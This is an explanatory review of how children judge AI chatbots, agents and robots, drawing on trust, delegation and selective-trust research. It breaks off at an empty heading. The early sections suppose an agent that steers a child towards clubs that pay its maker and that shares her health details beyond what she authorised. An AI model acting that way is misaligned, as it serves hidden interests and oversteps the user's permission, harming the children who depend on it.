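# How children judge the reliability and agency of AI systems that act for them

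## What does it mean for an AI system to act for a child?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, sending messages or buying things, while an ordinary chatbot only answers. Children and teenagers encounter both, and have to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer or let an agent act for them. Developmental psychologists have spent decades studying how children choose whom to believe, but far fewer researchers have studied how children decide which tasks to delegate.

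Suppose a 12-year-old has moved to a new town and wants to join a climbing club. She types one line asking an AI agent to find a club near her, fill in the form and email the organiser. In perhaps two minutes, the agent searches, compares four clubs, chooses one, enters her name, age, address and her mother's phone number on its sign-up page, and sends a message in her name to an adult she has never met.

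The child has three things to judge, which are easy to confuse: whether what the agent tells her is true, whether it can do the job, and whose purposes it serves. The agent reports that the club meets on Tuesdays and takes beginners, which a phone call would confirm or correct. Even if the agent has the right day, it could still swap the day and month in her date of birth or write to last year's organiser. The company that built it may also earn money from some clubs and not from others. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four British regulators, warns that the companies deploying agents may tune them to their own objectives, possibly through partnerships they do not disclose. She could check the report and the form line by line and find no sign of this.

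Truth, competence and purpose resemble categories from earlier research on adults. In *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on cases from aviation, shipping and factories, Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Competence covers roughly the first two. Truth needs its own category for children because most of the research on them concerns it. Lee and See also observe that people infer a sound mechanism from good results, and the designer's intent from the mechanism. Such inferences are unreliable in the club case, because an agent that steers children towards paying partners also needs to be good at filling in forms.

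Children sometimes draw these lines differently from adults. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers, and still called them trustworthy because they did what their makers built them to do. This view is coherent, but it judges a chatbot on purpose and competence and ignores truth. A child who answers "yes, I trust it" may therefore be judging any of the three.

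### Agents, delegation and oversight

An agent works toward a goal in a loop of planning and acting. It breaks the goal into smaller jobs, does one, takes in the result and goes on to the next, often by operating other software. Many assistants can look things up, as DRCF points out, so internet access alone does not make a chatbot an agent. If the girl had asked only for a list of clubs, she would have been using an assistant, even if it had searched fifty websites to make the list.

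Delegation means handing a task to another person or system and, importantly, letting them choose the steps. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe a user who delegates as giving up both the authority to carry out the task and a good deal of discretion over how to do it. They think this is unavoidable because people give instructions in loose everyday language. For example, "Find a club near me" doesn't specify how far is near, what the family can pay or whether a stranger may have the home address, so the agent has to fill in these details in some way.

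So an agent can complete a task and still overstep what the user authorised. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted such overstepping even when they rated the final result a success. The girl might get her place at the club and then learn that the email mentioned her asthma, which was accurate but which she never meant to share.

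Oversight means being able to follow what an agent does, notice an error, and stop or undo it. An agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, which DRCF notes makes the steps hard for a user to follow. Even a user who follows them may miss a mistake or notice it too late, since some steps, such as emailing a club organiser, can't be reliably undone. Those steps have to be checked before the agent takes them. DRCF wants clear thresholds at which an agent must stop and ask for a human's approval.

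Users seem to want something similar. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much of the work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should make the important decisions. The study suggests letting users have the AI carry out a task but choose the points where it needs their approval. The girl could let the agent search and type but make it wait before it presses Send. This would give her a chance to check the email, though she could still approve it without reading it.

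Agency attribution is a child's judgment that a thing has goals, intentions or choices of its own. Engineers call a system an "agent" because it acts in steps, whether or not it wants anything. A child can use an agent all day and think of it as a fancy remote control, while another child can credit a simple talking toy with wishes and moods. If the girl believes the agent picked the club because it likes her, she has attributed agency to it and also answered the question about purpose incorrectly.

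The girl's own agency is a third, separate concept. Voysey et al. (2026) report that philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and learning scientists have not agreed on how to separate agency from related ideas such as autonomy and empowerment. Some contributors to CAMCAD, an Oxford workshop on children and AI, described a child's agency as the capacity to examine AI systems critically and act on informed decisions. Others described it as the capacity to control one's own actions and shape one's surroundings. Under either description, delegating could increase or reduce the girl's agency. She gets into a club she might never have found, but misses the practice of choosing one and writing to an adult.

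### Trusting a source that is right 80% of the time

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust, which other writers call undertrust, is trust that falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system and failed to step in while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted their automated controllers, rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

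Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, each ask ten questions of a source that is right 80% of the time, and each gets eight correct answers. Ana believes all ten answers, so she forms eight true beliefs and two false ones. Ben believes none, so he avoids the two errors but also rejects eight correct answers. Ana's trust is high and Ben's is low, but neither is calibrated, because both children would respond the same way if the source were right half the time or 99% of the time.

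Believing everything is indeed Ana's best option with a source this good, if she can only believe or disbelieve and has no idea which two answers are wrong. Her mistake starts to matter once she can check answers and some errors are more serious than others. A calibrated child treats each answer as having a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If a check takes two minutes and always catches the error, it saves time on average whenever a mistake would waste more than ten minutes, since a fifth of ten is two. The colour of the club's T-shirts can go unchecked, but the address is worth checking because a wrong one would mean an evening on the wrong side of town.

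The 80% is also only an average. The same source might be right 95% of the time about opening hours and 65% of the time about prices, and a child who asks about both equally often would see 80% overall. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that follows such differences between functions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, likewise emphasises users recognising when a system is and isn't reliable and adapting how far they rely on it, regardless of their average level of trust.

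"Teach children to trust AI less" is therefore a poor summary of the goal, because it would turn Ana into Ben. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) counts blanket rejection as a failure alongside blind acceptance, because people who reject a system that works lose its benefits. Low trust also doesn't guarantee vigilance. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which the automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants. Among them, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the rest detected 18.7%. This is a single surprising result and too little to base a curriculum on, but it shows that a general attitude can be a bad guide to who catches mistakes.

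A child could know exactly how often an agent's answers are right and still badly overtrust it with an errand, because an errand can involve several steps that all have to go well. In an invented example, the agent has an 80% chance of getting each of three steps right: the club, the form and the email. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three go well is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. In practice, the chance could be a good deal higher, because errors may cluster and the agent may catch some of its own mistakes.

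### Whose agent is it?

The girl in the example picked the agent, wrote its instruction and could in principle stop it. Much of the AI in a child's life gives her none of these options. The organisers of CAMCAD point out that AI can shape a child's experience when the child uses it, when an adult acts as an intermediary, or when it is part of the child's surroundings.

Her father's agent might sign her up, or her school might run an agent that assigns pupils to after-school clubs. In both cases the agent's actions affect her, but it doesn't take instructions from her. She may never see what the adult asked for, and if anyone can stop the agent, it is the adult. When the school runs the agent, she also has to consider the school's aims as well as the company's. The school might care more about filling its classes than about letting her climb. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network that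 surveys children across Europe, reports that some countries are already working with large technology companies to embed AI in their school systems. The adult who gives the instructions may not know the technology better than she does. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) found that children in the countries it covers were over three times more likely than their parents or caregivers to use AI.

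When a household shares a device, it can be harder to tell whom the AI system is acting for. Several people give it instructions, and an agent that stores past interactions may carry one person's preferences into another's task. If a girl's brother asked the kitchen speaker last week for the cheapest sports clubs in town, it may choose a cheap club for her without her knowing why. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) proposes a single household agent that balances autonomy, safety and fairness among the people living there, a design problem that barely exists when one person has one chatbot. Sharing can start with a subscription. Darko, a 13-year-old in Serbia, told EU Kids Online's interviewers that his family might pay one fee for ChatGPT so that they could all use it.

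Even the phrase "an agent the child uses" can suggest more choice than the child had. Katarina, 15, also from Serbia, first encountered AI when a Snapchat update added a chatbot without her installing anything, and she said, "I don't know who I'm writing to."

### How many children use AI, and what researchers have tested

Most children in richer countries have used some form of AI. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 86% use it and 24% use it every day. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, and among those aged 9 to 12, 58% had. In Europe, EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries between April and November 2025 and found that 72% had used generative AI in the past month. Use varied widely by age and country. It was 45% at ages 9 to 10 and 86% at ages 15 to 16, and 40% in Ireland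 and 94% in Austria.

Neither figure measures how many children delegate tasks to AI. The American survey described AI to children as a program that can answer questions, create things and help with tasks, and gave chatbots, search summaries, image and video tools, learning tools and writing assistants as examples. None of these is a system that books, buys or sends things. The European survey described AI that creates new content on request. Its closest finding to delegation is that some teenagers give whole homework assignments to a chatbot and paste in the result. These teenagers still copy and submit the work themselves, so they handle it before a teacher sees it, whereas an AI system could send the email to the climbing club without the child handling it first.

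The American survey offers a small hint that children's judgements about AI develop unevenly. While 71% knew that a chatbot might use what they type to train or improve the AI, which bears on whose purposes it serves, only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. Two quiz questions are weak evidence, but a child who understands the company's interests may still be quite wrong about the accuracy of its product.

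Experiments also rarely give a child an agent, let it act, and watch what the child does next. Most test belief: a child hears something from a person or a device, and the researcher records whether the child accepts it. In the selective trust experiment, for example, two informants disagree and the child picks one. Ozturk and colleagues observe that researchers typically measure trust in AI with a questionnaire after the interaction or a thumbs up or down.

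Findings about what children believe may not show what they will do when they delegate. On Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only as far as time, effort and circumstances allow. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* likewise notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate. Belief experiments also leave out most of what makes delegation hard, because the researcher has already set out the claims for the child to compare and the child has no running process to interrupt. A 12-year-old might be very good at picking the more accurate of two informants and still never open the sent folder to see what the organiser received.

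## How do children decide which people to trust?

In the standard selective trust experiment, a child of about 3 or 4 watches two adults name household objects. *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reported one of the first versions, and dozens of teams have since varied it. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) used short films of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. A man puts a familiar object between them, such as a brush, and asks each woman what it is. One calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. Over four objects, one woman is always right and the other is always wrong.

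The man then puts down something few preschoolers could name, such as a grey rubber squeegee. One woman calls it a "toma" and the other calls it a "gobi". The researchers invented both words, so the child can judge only by the women's earlier performance.

Researchers ask up to three kinds of question. In the explicit judgement question, the child says which woman was not very good at naming things. In the ask question, the child chooses which woman to ask about a new object before either has named it. In the endorse question, the child hears both women name the object and then says whether it is a toma or a gobi. The ask question is the closest to delegation because the child commits to a person before hearing the answer, although she gets only a word in return. *How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found that even the youngest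 children accepted new words selectively. Children's understanding of who is a good source of knowledge, which the ask question draws on, developed more with age.

Each question has two possible answers, so a child who guesses will be right about half the time. With four new objects, about one guesser in 16 would choose the accurate woman every time. One child's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the child wasn't guessing, so researchers compare a group's average with 50%.

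Early results suggested that children begin to use accuracy at about 4. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, found that 4-year-olds preferred the accurate informant and 3-year-olds did not, though both ages preferred someone who knew the names of objects to someone who admitted not knowing them. Pasquini and colleagues wondered whether the younger children were forgetting which informant was which. They referred to the two women by their shirts, kept them in the same places and added a fourth familiar object. According to Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, after every trial the experimenter also repeated what both women had said. With these changes, 3-year-olds chose the accurate woman too, but because several things changed at once, it is hard to know which helped.

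Most people are right some of the time, so Pasquini and colleagues also tested women who named three of the four objects correctly, or only one. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every pairing, including when one had named three objects correctly and the other only one. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the women had a perfect record. They chose at chance between a woman who had been right three times and one who had never been right. They seem to distrust anyone who makes a single mistake, so they have no way to choose once both women have made one. A child who followed this rule with Ana and Ben's source, which was right 80% of the time, would soon treat it like a source that was always wrong.

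Four-year-olds do better, but their success falls well short of calibrated trust, because a child only has to rank two informants to pick the better one. A 4-year-old who prefers the woman who was right 75% of the time would pass the experiment even if the child went on to believe everything the woman said.

### Accuracy against accent, age and kindness

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combines 51 studies, containing 88 experiments with 3- to 6-year-olds, in three meta-analyses. In one, informants differed in epistemic cues such as past accuracy, and children favoured the informant who knew more. In another, informants differed in social cues, and children favoured the one with positive social characteristics. Both pooled effects were medium to large. Four-year-olds were more likely than 3-year-olds to endorse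 what the knowledgeable informant said.

An earlier review by Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, gives separate figures for past accuracy. At age 3, the median effect size, d, was 0.60 for ask questions and 0.61 for endorse questions. At age 4, the figures were 0.80 and 0.96. In a two-choice task, d is roughly the distance between the group's average score and chance, divided by how widely the children's scores are spread. If scores out of four have a standard deviation of one point, an effect of 0.60 means that children choose the accurate informant an average of 2.6 times out of four, and an effect of 0.96 means almost three times. These effects are large by the standards of psychology, but in this illustration a typical 4-year-old still sides about a quarter of the time with the person who called a brush a plate.

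The remaining meta-analysis covered experiments in which the more knowledgeable informant was also the less appealing one. Three-year-olds showed no reliable preference for the knowledgeable informant, while 4- to 6-year-olds consistently did. Accent can create this conflict, because young children tend to prefer people who sound like those around them. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) had a native speaker and a foreign-accented speaker name objects, one accurately and one not. Children of 4 and 5 later accepted new names from the accurate speaker whatever her accent, but 3-year-olds did not. In a further experiment with 72 children, 4-year-olds also favored the more accurate speaker when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%.

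However, three-year-olds sometimes put accuracy ahead of social cues such as age. *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (Corriveau, Meints and Harris, 2009) describes an experiment by Jaswal and Neely in which 3- and 4-year-olds at first trusted an adult more than a child, but switched to the child when the adult made mistakes and the child did not.

The 2019 review, by contrast, found effectively no preference for the accurate person when social characteristics conflicted with accuracy. The median effects were −0.03 for ask questions and −0.17 for endorse questions. But these figures pool preschoolers of different ages, so they could hide 3-year-olds following the nicer informant and 4-year-olds following the more accurate one. The 2020 analysis separates the ages, so it better shows what changes at 4.

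Social cues can also lead children to trust someone when they have no information about accuracy. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, a study of 169 preschoolers, children chose to ask a teacher who gave rewards, and to agree with that teacher, more often than chance. Whether this is a mistake depends on what children can correctly infer from the rewards. A kind teacher may be more likely to help, and for a small child that could matter as much as whether she knows the names of unfamiliar objects.

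### Reasoning or impressions?

A 4-year-old might pick the accurate woman because he has worked out that she knows more words, or just because she seemed better. He would say "toma" either way, so the standard experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) collects the evidence for each and proposes a way to reconcile them.

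Children sometimes choose whom to trust in ways that are hard to explain as reasoning. Hermes and colleagues cite experiments in which 3- to 5-year-olds preferred to learn words from strong people over weak ones and from attractive people over unattractive ones. Young children also expect nice people to be clever, and vice versa. Strength has no bearing on whether someone knows what an object is called, so these children seem to be letting a good impression of one quality influence their judgment of another.

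Yet children of the same ages can be discriminating about whom they trust. After meeting one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them, they went to the first for a name and the second for a repair. They took questions about food to adults and questions about toys to other children. In research described in *Gaining knowledge via other minds*, children believed an informant about the colour of a hidden toy if she had looked at it, and about its softness if she had felt it. In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009), 67 children aged 3 to 5 tried to identify a hidden toy with help from a puppet. They excused the puppet's earlier mistakes when it had lacked the information to answer correctly, which suggests that they weren't relying only on impressions.

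The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued for a simpler explanation, that children may just pay more attention to the accurate speaker because her words match what they see. They would then learn more of her new words without reasoning about her or forming an impression of her. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the usual order. Forty-two 5-year-olds first heard two women disagree about which of two strange objects was the "Mido". The women named familiar things only afterwards, and one of them called a baby a car and an apple a house.

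When the researchers asked again which object was the Mido, 29 of the 42 children (69%) chose the one the accurate woman had pointed to. Sixteen of these 29 explained their choice by citing the speakers' reliability. The children had heard the conflicting claims before they knew anything about either woman's accuracy, so a habit of watching the accurate woman can't explain the result. The result shows only what 5-year-olds can do, and the analysis excluded children who could not remember which woman had said what.

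Hermes and colleagues suggest that children use both methods. In their dual-process account, fast, automatic judgements provide a default answer, and slower reasoning sometimes overrules it. The account includes at least two defaults: trust people in general, and when people disagree, trust whoever seems better overall. Reasoning takes over when these rules give no clear answer, provided the child knows enough about the subject and has the mental capacity to think it through.

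In one experiment, children met either a strong person and a weak one, or an accurate person and an inaccurate one, and judged who would be good at lifting a heavy dumbbell and who would know the names of new objects. They chose the more competent person for both, expecting the strong person to know the names and the accurate person to be able to lift the dumbbell. The same children then met one person who was strong and another who was knowledgeable. Neither was better overall, and the children matched the person to the problem. Only those who could correctly say who was smart and who was strong did this. Older children did it more often, as did children with better executive function, which includes the ability to hold information in mind and resist a first impulse.

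The same children switched methods, which is good evidence that reasoning doesn't simply replace impressions as children grow up. But the dumbbell answers may be reasonable. A child who has to choose between two strangers, and knows only that one of them is bad at naming brushes, can't tell which is stronger. Picking the one who has done something well does no harm, and an adult might well do the same.

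Children's performance varies a lot from task to task, which is a bigger difficulty for any account of this kind. *Savvy or haphazard?*, a study of 176 children aged 3 to 6, compared how the same children used an informant's past accuracy, confidence and whether the informant had seen what they were describing. Their scores were mostly uncorrelated across tasks. Neither executive function nor theory of mind, the understanding that other people have beliefs and wishes of their own, predicted how well they did. Perhaps children have several separate skills rather than a general talent for choosing whom to trust. The tasks may also be too short to measure one child well, since a couple of lucky guesses can considerably change a score out of four. In either case, a 4-year-old who passes the test with the two women may still be easy to fool in another setting.

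### When only one person is talking

In the standard experiment, the child hears from a second person who disagrees with the first. Young children often don't have that help in everyday life, and without it they can keep trusting someone who misleads them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an experimenter misled 3-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. Some children heard her say it was in the wrong place, and others saw her put an arrow there. All of them searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the opposite place, while those who heard the false claim kept believing it. Hermes and colleagues note that 3-year-olds have kept following an adult's false directions even after eight trials, and that in other experiments young children believed an informant whom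 the researchers had introduced as a "big liar".

Mascaro and Morin (2015) conclude in *Epistemology for Beginners* that 3-year-olds understand what it means for a statement to be false but are too trusting to apply the concept unprompted. In their experiment, children looked for a coin in one of two boxes. When a puppet said that the coin was in the white box and the experimenter added that this was not true, 10 of 13 two-year-olds chose the white box anyway, but 3-year-olds could use the information that a claim was false. Children this young have good reason to be trusting, since they know little and depend on a few adults for food and comfort as well as facts. Distrusting those adults would harm them more than the occasional false belief.

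This might also explain why children sometimes give less weight to people's errors than to machines' errors. In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), 3- and 4-year-olds kept a general trust in humans who had been wrong, but not in robots or voice assistants that had been wrong.

Some children who seem gullible may just be polite. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an experimenter's surprising claim and found it was false. Between 29% and 43% of them, depending on who the experimenter was, still said they agreed with it. What a child says she agrees with is therefore imperfect evidence of what she believes.

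### Rivals and confident voices

An informant may know the truth and have a reason to hide it. In *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020) review research suggesting that children begin to allow for this at about age 5. Most of that research comes from Western cities, so they ran a version in a village in northern Namibia with 64 Hai||om children aged 4 to 8, whose community lived by hunting and gathering until recently. One child saw which of two balls held a sweet and placed a stick as a hint for a partner. In the cooperative game, both children won if the partner chose correctly. In the competitive game, the child who gave the hint won if the partner chose wrongly.

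Children mistrusted hints more often in the competitive game, as Western children do. But the senders rarely lied in either game, so much of this mistrust was unnecessary. Mistrust also did not clearly increase with age. The experimenter helped the children see the conflict of interest by explaining who would win what and checking that they understood, and left out pairs who didn't. A child whose adviser earns a commission would not usually get this help, and a 5-year-old who mistrusts a rival in a game may not realize that a helpful stranger has something to gain.

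Confidence is another cue that can mislead, because people can sound sure of things they don't know. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) examined what happens when confidence conflicts with accuracy. According to Popular Science's *Pretty Big Liars*, the experiment involved 96 children aged 4 and 5. In the conflict condition, one woman guessed hesitantly that whales live in the water, while another announced, "Whales live in the ground!" Both then talked about animals the children didn't know, the first still hesitant and the second still confident.

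Children who had no information about accuracy sided with the confident speaker 58.8% of the time, a small but reliable preference. Those who had heard the confident speaker make mistakes sided with her about 40% of the time (1.6 of four trials). Past errors outweighed confidence overall, but the 4-year-olds were as likely to choose the confident speaker as the hesitant one, so the 5-year-olds must account for most of the shift towards accuracy.

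Older children can compromise between conflicting accounts instead of picking one. *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Baer, Engelmann and Kidd had 92 children aged 5 to 10 play detective. Two witnesses described a monster criminal, and the children chose among four suspects with different numbers of spots. When one witness was clearly more confident, children of all ages tended to accept that witness's answer. When two equally confident witnesses disagreed, children of about 8 and over often chose a suspect in between, such as one with six spots when the witnesses had said four and eight. Younger children did not show this preference.

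The researchers see this as a step towards forming beliefs of one's own, and it is a sensible way to handle two rough estimates. It won't work for every disagreement, though. If one person says that the climbing club meets on Tuesdays and another says Thursdays, the midpoint, Wednesday, is probably wrong, and the child needs to check. Children in the experiment couldn't check, and the witnesses had no track record, so the results don't show whether an 8-year-old would discount someone who is often confidently wrong.

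Sounding informative can earn trust in a similar way. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children heard some speakers make informative claims that the children couldn't verify, and others state truisms. By age 5, they clearly preferred to learn new names from the informative speakers. This is reasonable, because a truism such as "a dog is a dog" teaches them nothing. But a speaker can also gain a child's trust by making many claims that nobody has checked.

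### Would they leave with a stranger?

In all these experiments, children respond with a word, a point or a guess. Kang Lee, a developmental psychologist, began to doubt the experiments after watching an American television programme that staged child abductions. He recalls in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that every child in the programme, including the teenagers, walked away with the stranger. Years later, he and his colleagues took the selective trust experiment to a Chinese preschool. They tested 240 children aged 3 to 6, with the approval of an ethics committee (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*).

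A researcher whom the child knew took her to the playground, played with her, then made an excuse to leave and told her to stay there. A stranger then came up and claimed to work at the school. For half the children, the stranger correctly gave the child's class number, her teacher's surname and her mother's name. For the other half, the stranger got these details wrong and apologised if the child objected. The stranger then invited the child to come along and collect a gift.

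In the experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Stranger Danger*, 80% of the 3- and 4-year-olds left with a female stranger if her information was right, and 73% left if it was wrong. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, the figures were 77% and 44%. The younger children did notice the mistakes, since they hesitated longer before going. When the stranger was a man, about half the children refused to go whether or not his information was right. Across both experiments, Lee reports, 76% of the younger children and nearly half of the older ones left.

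The older children's results show that accuracy can affect what children do as well as what they say. Even so, 44% of them went off with a woman who had just got their mother's name wrong. Lee attributes the difference from laboratory results to the laboratory's more controlled conditions. In the playground, there was no second adult to contradict the stranger, and the child had to refuse a present from an adult face to face.

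The 77% who left with the well-informed woman are the more worrying group, because they may have been applying the rule that counts as success in the laboratory. Someone who has named a brush and a spoon correctly is a good person to ask about a squeegee, because past accuracy can help a child judge whether the next statement is true. But here the child needed to judge what the woman wanted, and knowing a mother's name is no evidence of good intentions, since a stranger can find it out.

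*The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller Chinese study with a more alarming invitation. A stranger entered a kindergarten classroom, named the child's parents correctly or incorrectly, and offered a gift that was in a car outside. Sixty children met a woman and another 60 met a man. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds who met the woman, 68.8% left when the names were right and 57.1% when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds who met her, 46.7% left when the names were right, and only one child left when they were wrong.

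Four of 15 older children left with the man when he had their parents' names right, and one of 15 did when he had them wrong. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds, seven of 15 left with him when he had the names right, and 11 of 15 did when he had them wrong. The groups are too small to read much into that reversal, but it gives no sign that the younger children were using accuracy to protect themselves.

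After each child decided, Mou and colleagues also asked whether parents and teachers had taught them not to leave with strangers, and compared the answers with the adults' reports. In the experiment with the man, the researchers counted all 34 children who refused as having this safety knowledge, compared with six of the 23 who left and whose answers they analyzed. Lessons about strangers may well help children refuse, but the comparison mixes the two age groups, and older children might be better both at remembering the lesson and at refusing.

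In *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026), Li et al. tested 121 Chinese children aged 3 to 5 and found that those with better theory of mind were harder to lure away. In a second study, of 47 children, training 3-year-olds in theory of mind made them less likely to go with the stranger, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation in the first. But *Savvy or haphazard?* found that theory of mind did not predict how well children chose between informants, so it may matter more for working out what someone wants than for working out who knows the right word.

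## Do children judge robots, voice assistants and search engines by the same standards?

Researchers have rerun the selective trust experiment with a robot or a smart speaker in place of an adult to find out whether children hold machines to the same standards as people. Many use Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot that can talk, gesture and walk, and that follows a script during the experiment. Children seem to reward accuracy about equally in people and machines. After a mistake, though, they were more lenient towards the person in some experiments, favoured the machine in others, and treated the two alike in a few.

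### When the only informant is wrong

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more …*, gave each of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 one informant, either the robot Nao or a woman. The informant named familiar objects, such as a ball or a book, either correctly or incorrectly. It or she then named new objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted those names. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's. A separate experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, to reduce the pressure to agree with the informant.

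Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. The researchers then split the children at the median age, about 4 years and 7 months. The older half discounted any informant who had been wrong, human or robot. The younger half accepted more new names from the inaccurate woman than from the inaccurate robot. An earlier conference abstract by Li and Yow, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, had attributed this leniency to preschoolers in general. Dividing the children into four conditions and two age groups left about 15 in each group, so the age at which the leniency fades is uncertain.

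A larger Chinese experiment, reported in *Living in a digital ecology*, also tested voice assistants. Geng, Zeng and Huang randomly assigned 180 preschoolers, who were just over 4 on average, to an accurate or inaccurate person, robot or voice assistant. Again, only the person kept the children's trust after being wrong. The voice assistant has no face or body, so the robot's odd appearance can't fully explain the children's strictness.

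The children in these two experiments judged the robot quite sensibly, by its record, and made an exception for the human, so "young children distrust robots" would be a misleading summary. The 3-year-olds who kept searching for a sticker wherever an adult told them to look may have been making the same exception. If so, young children's trust in what people tell them doesn't fully extend to machines.

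### An accurate robot against an inaccurate person

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked Canadian children to choose between a robot, Nao, and a person. According to Concordia University's *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023), children aged 3 and 5 watched a film over Zoom of Nao sitting beside a young woman. Nao named familiar objects correctly. The woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog. Both then gave invented names to things the children wouldn't recognise, including the top of a turkey baster and a roll of twine.

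The 5-year-olds were much more likely to use the robot's word than the woman's, even though they knew that the robot, Nao, had mechanical parts inside. The 3-year-olds used both words equally often. When Baumann and colleagues repeated the experiment with new children and Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck, they got the same pattern at both ages, so a humanlike body made little difference.

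The 3-year-olds' even split needs explaining, because children of that age can tell which of two women to trust when one is always right and the other always wrong. *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024) makes it less likely that they had forgotten which informant was which. In that experiment, a robot pointed at a transparent box with a toy inside and a human pointed at an empty one. The boxes then became opaque. The 3-year-olds correctly identified the robot as the accurate one and asked it for help more often than the human. But once both had pointed, the children followed the human as often as the robot, despite knowing that the robot had been more accurate.

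Further experiments with silent informants suggest that children overcome their reluctance to trust a competent robot over an incompetent human by about age 5. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, report two studies in which 3-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with the robot. The 5-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, although it didn't talk and showed few signs of having a mind.

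Children may rely on a robot's gestures as much as on a person's. In *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human*, the speaker pointed to one thing but said another. Children tended to follow the pointing, and did so no more for a robot than for a human. Following a robot's pointing doesn't mean that children see an intention behind it. Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* describes research from 2026 in which children inferred intent from a human's gaze but not from a robot's.

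In earlier work summarised by the British Psychological Society, Brink and Wellman concluded instead that young children had to see a machine as having some kind of mind, as well as being accurate, before they would trust it. Older children may react differently, according to the summary, which would fit the 5-year-olds who learned from Cozmo. But Cozmo moves around and supplied words in the experiment, so it is hardly a plain machine.

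Baumann and colleagues always made the robot right and the woman wrong, so a 5-year-old who simply liked robots would have passed their test. Stower, Kappas and Sommer addressed this problem in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, an online experiment with 111 children aged 3 to 6. Some children watched videos of an accurate robot and an inaccurate human, some saw the reverse, and others saw an accurate robot and an accurate human.

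Children preferred whichever informant, robot or human, had been accurate. When both had been accurate, they leaned towards the robot. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that children also tended to favour the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to. The youngest children leaned towards the robot most, and older children increasingly preferred the human. This is roughly the opposite of the age pattern in Singapore and Canada.

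Dolan notes that novelty may explain some of the robot's appeal. When both informants have perfect records, a child loses nothing by picking the more entertaining one, so this preference isn't overtrust. It could become overtrust if the child kept choosing the robot after the robot started making mistakes. Stower and colleagues had no group in which both informants were wrong, so their experiment can't show whether a child would forgive the robot's errors more readily than the human's.

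The children interpreted the errors differently, picking out the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, as doing things on purpose. Nearly every adult knows what a ball is, so a person who calls one a shoe is probably joking or lying. A robot that makes the same mistake may just be broken.

### Accidents, apologies and bad intentions

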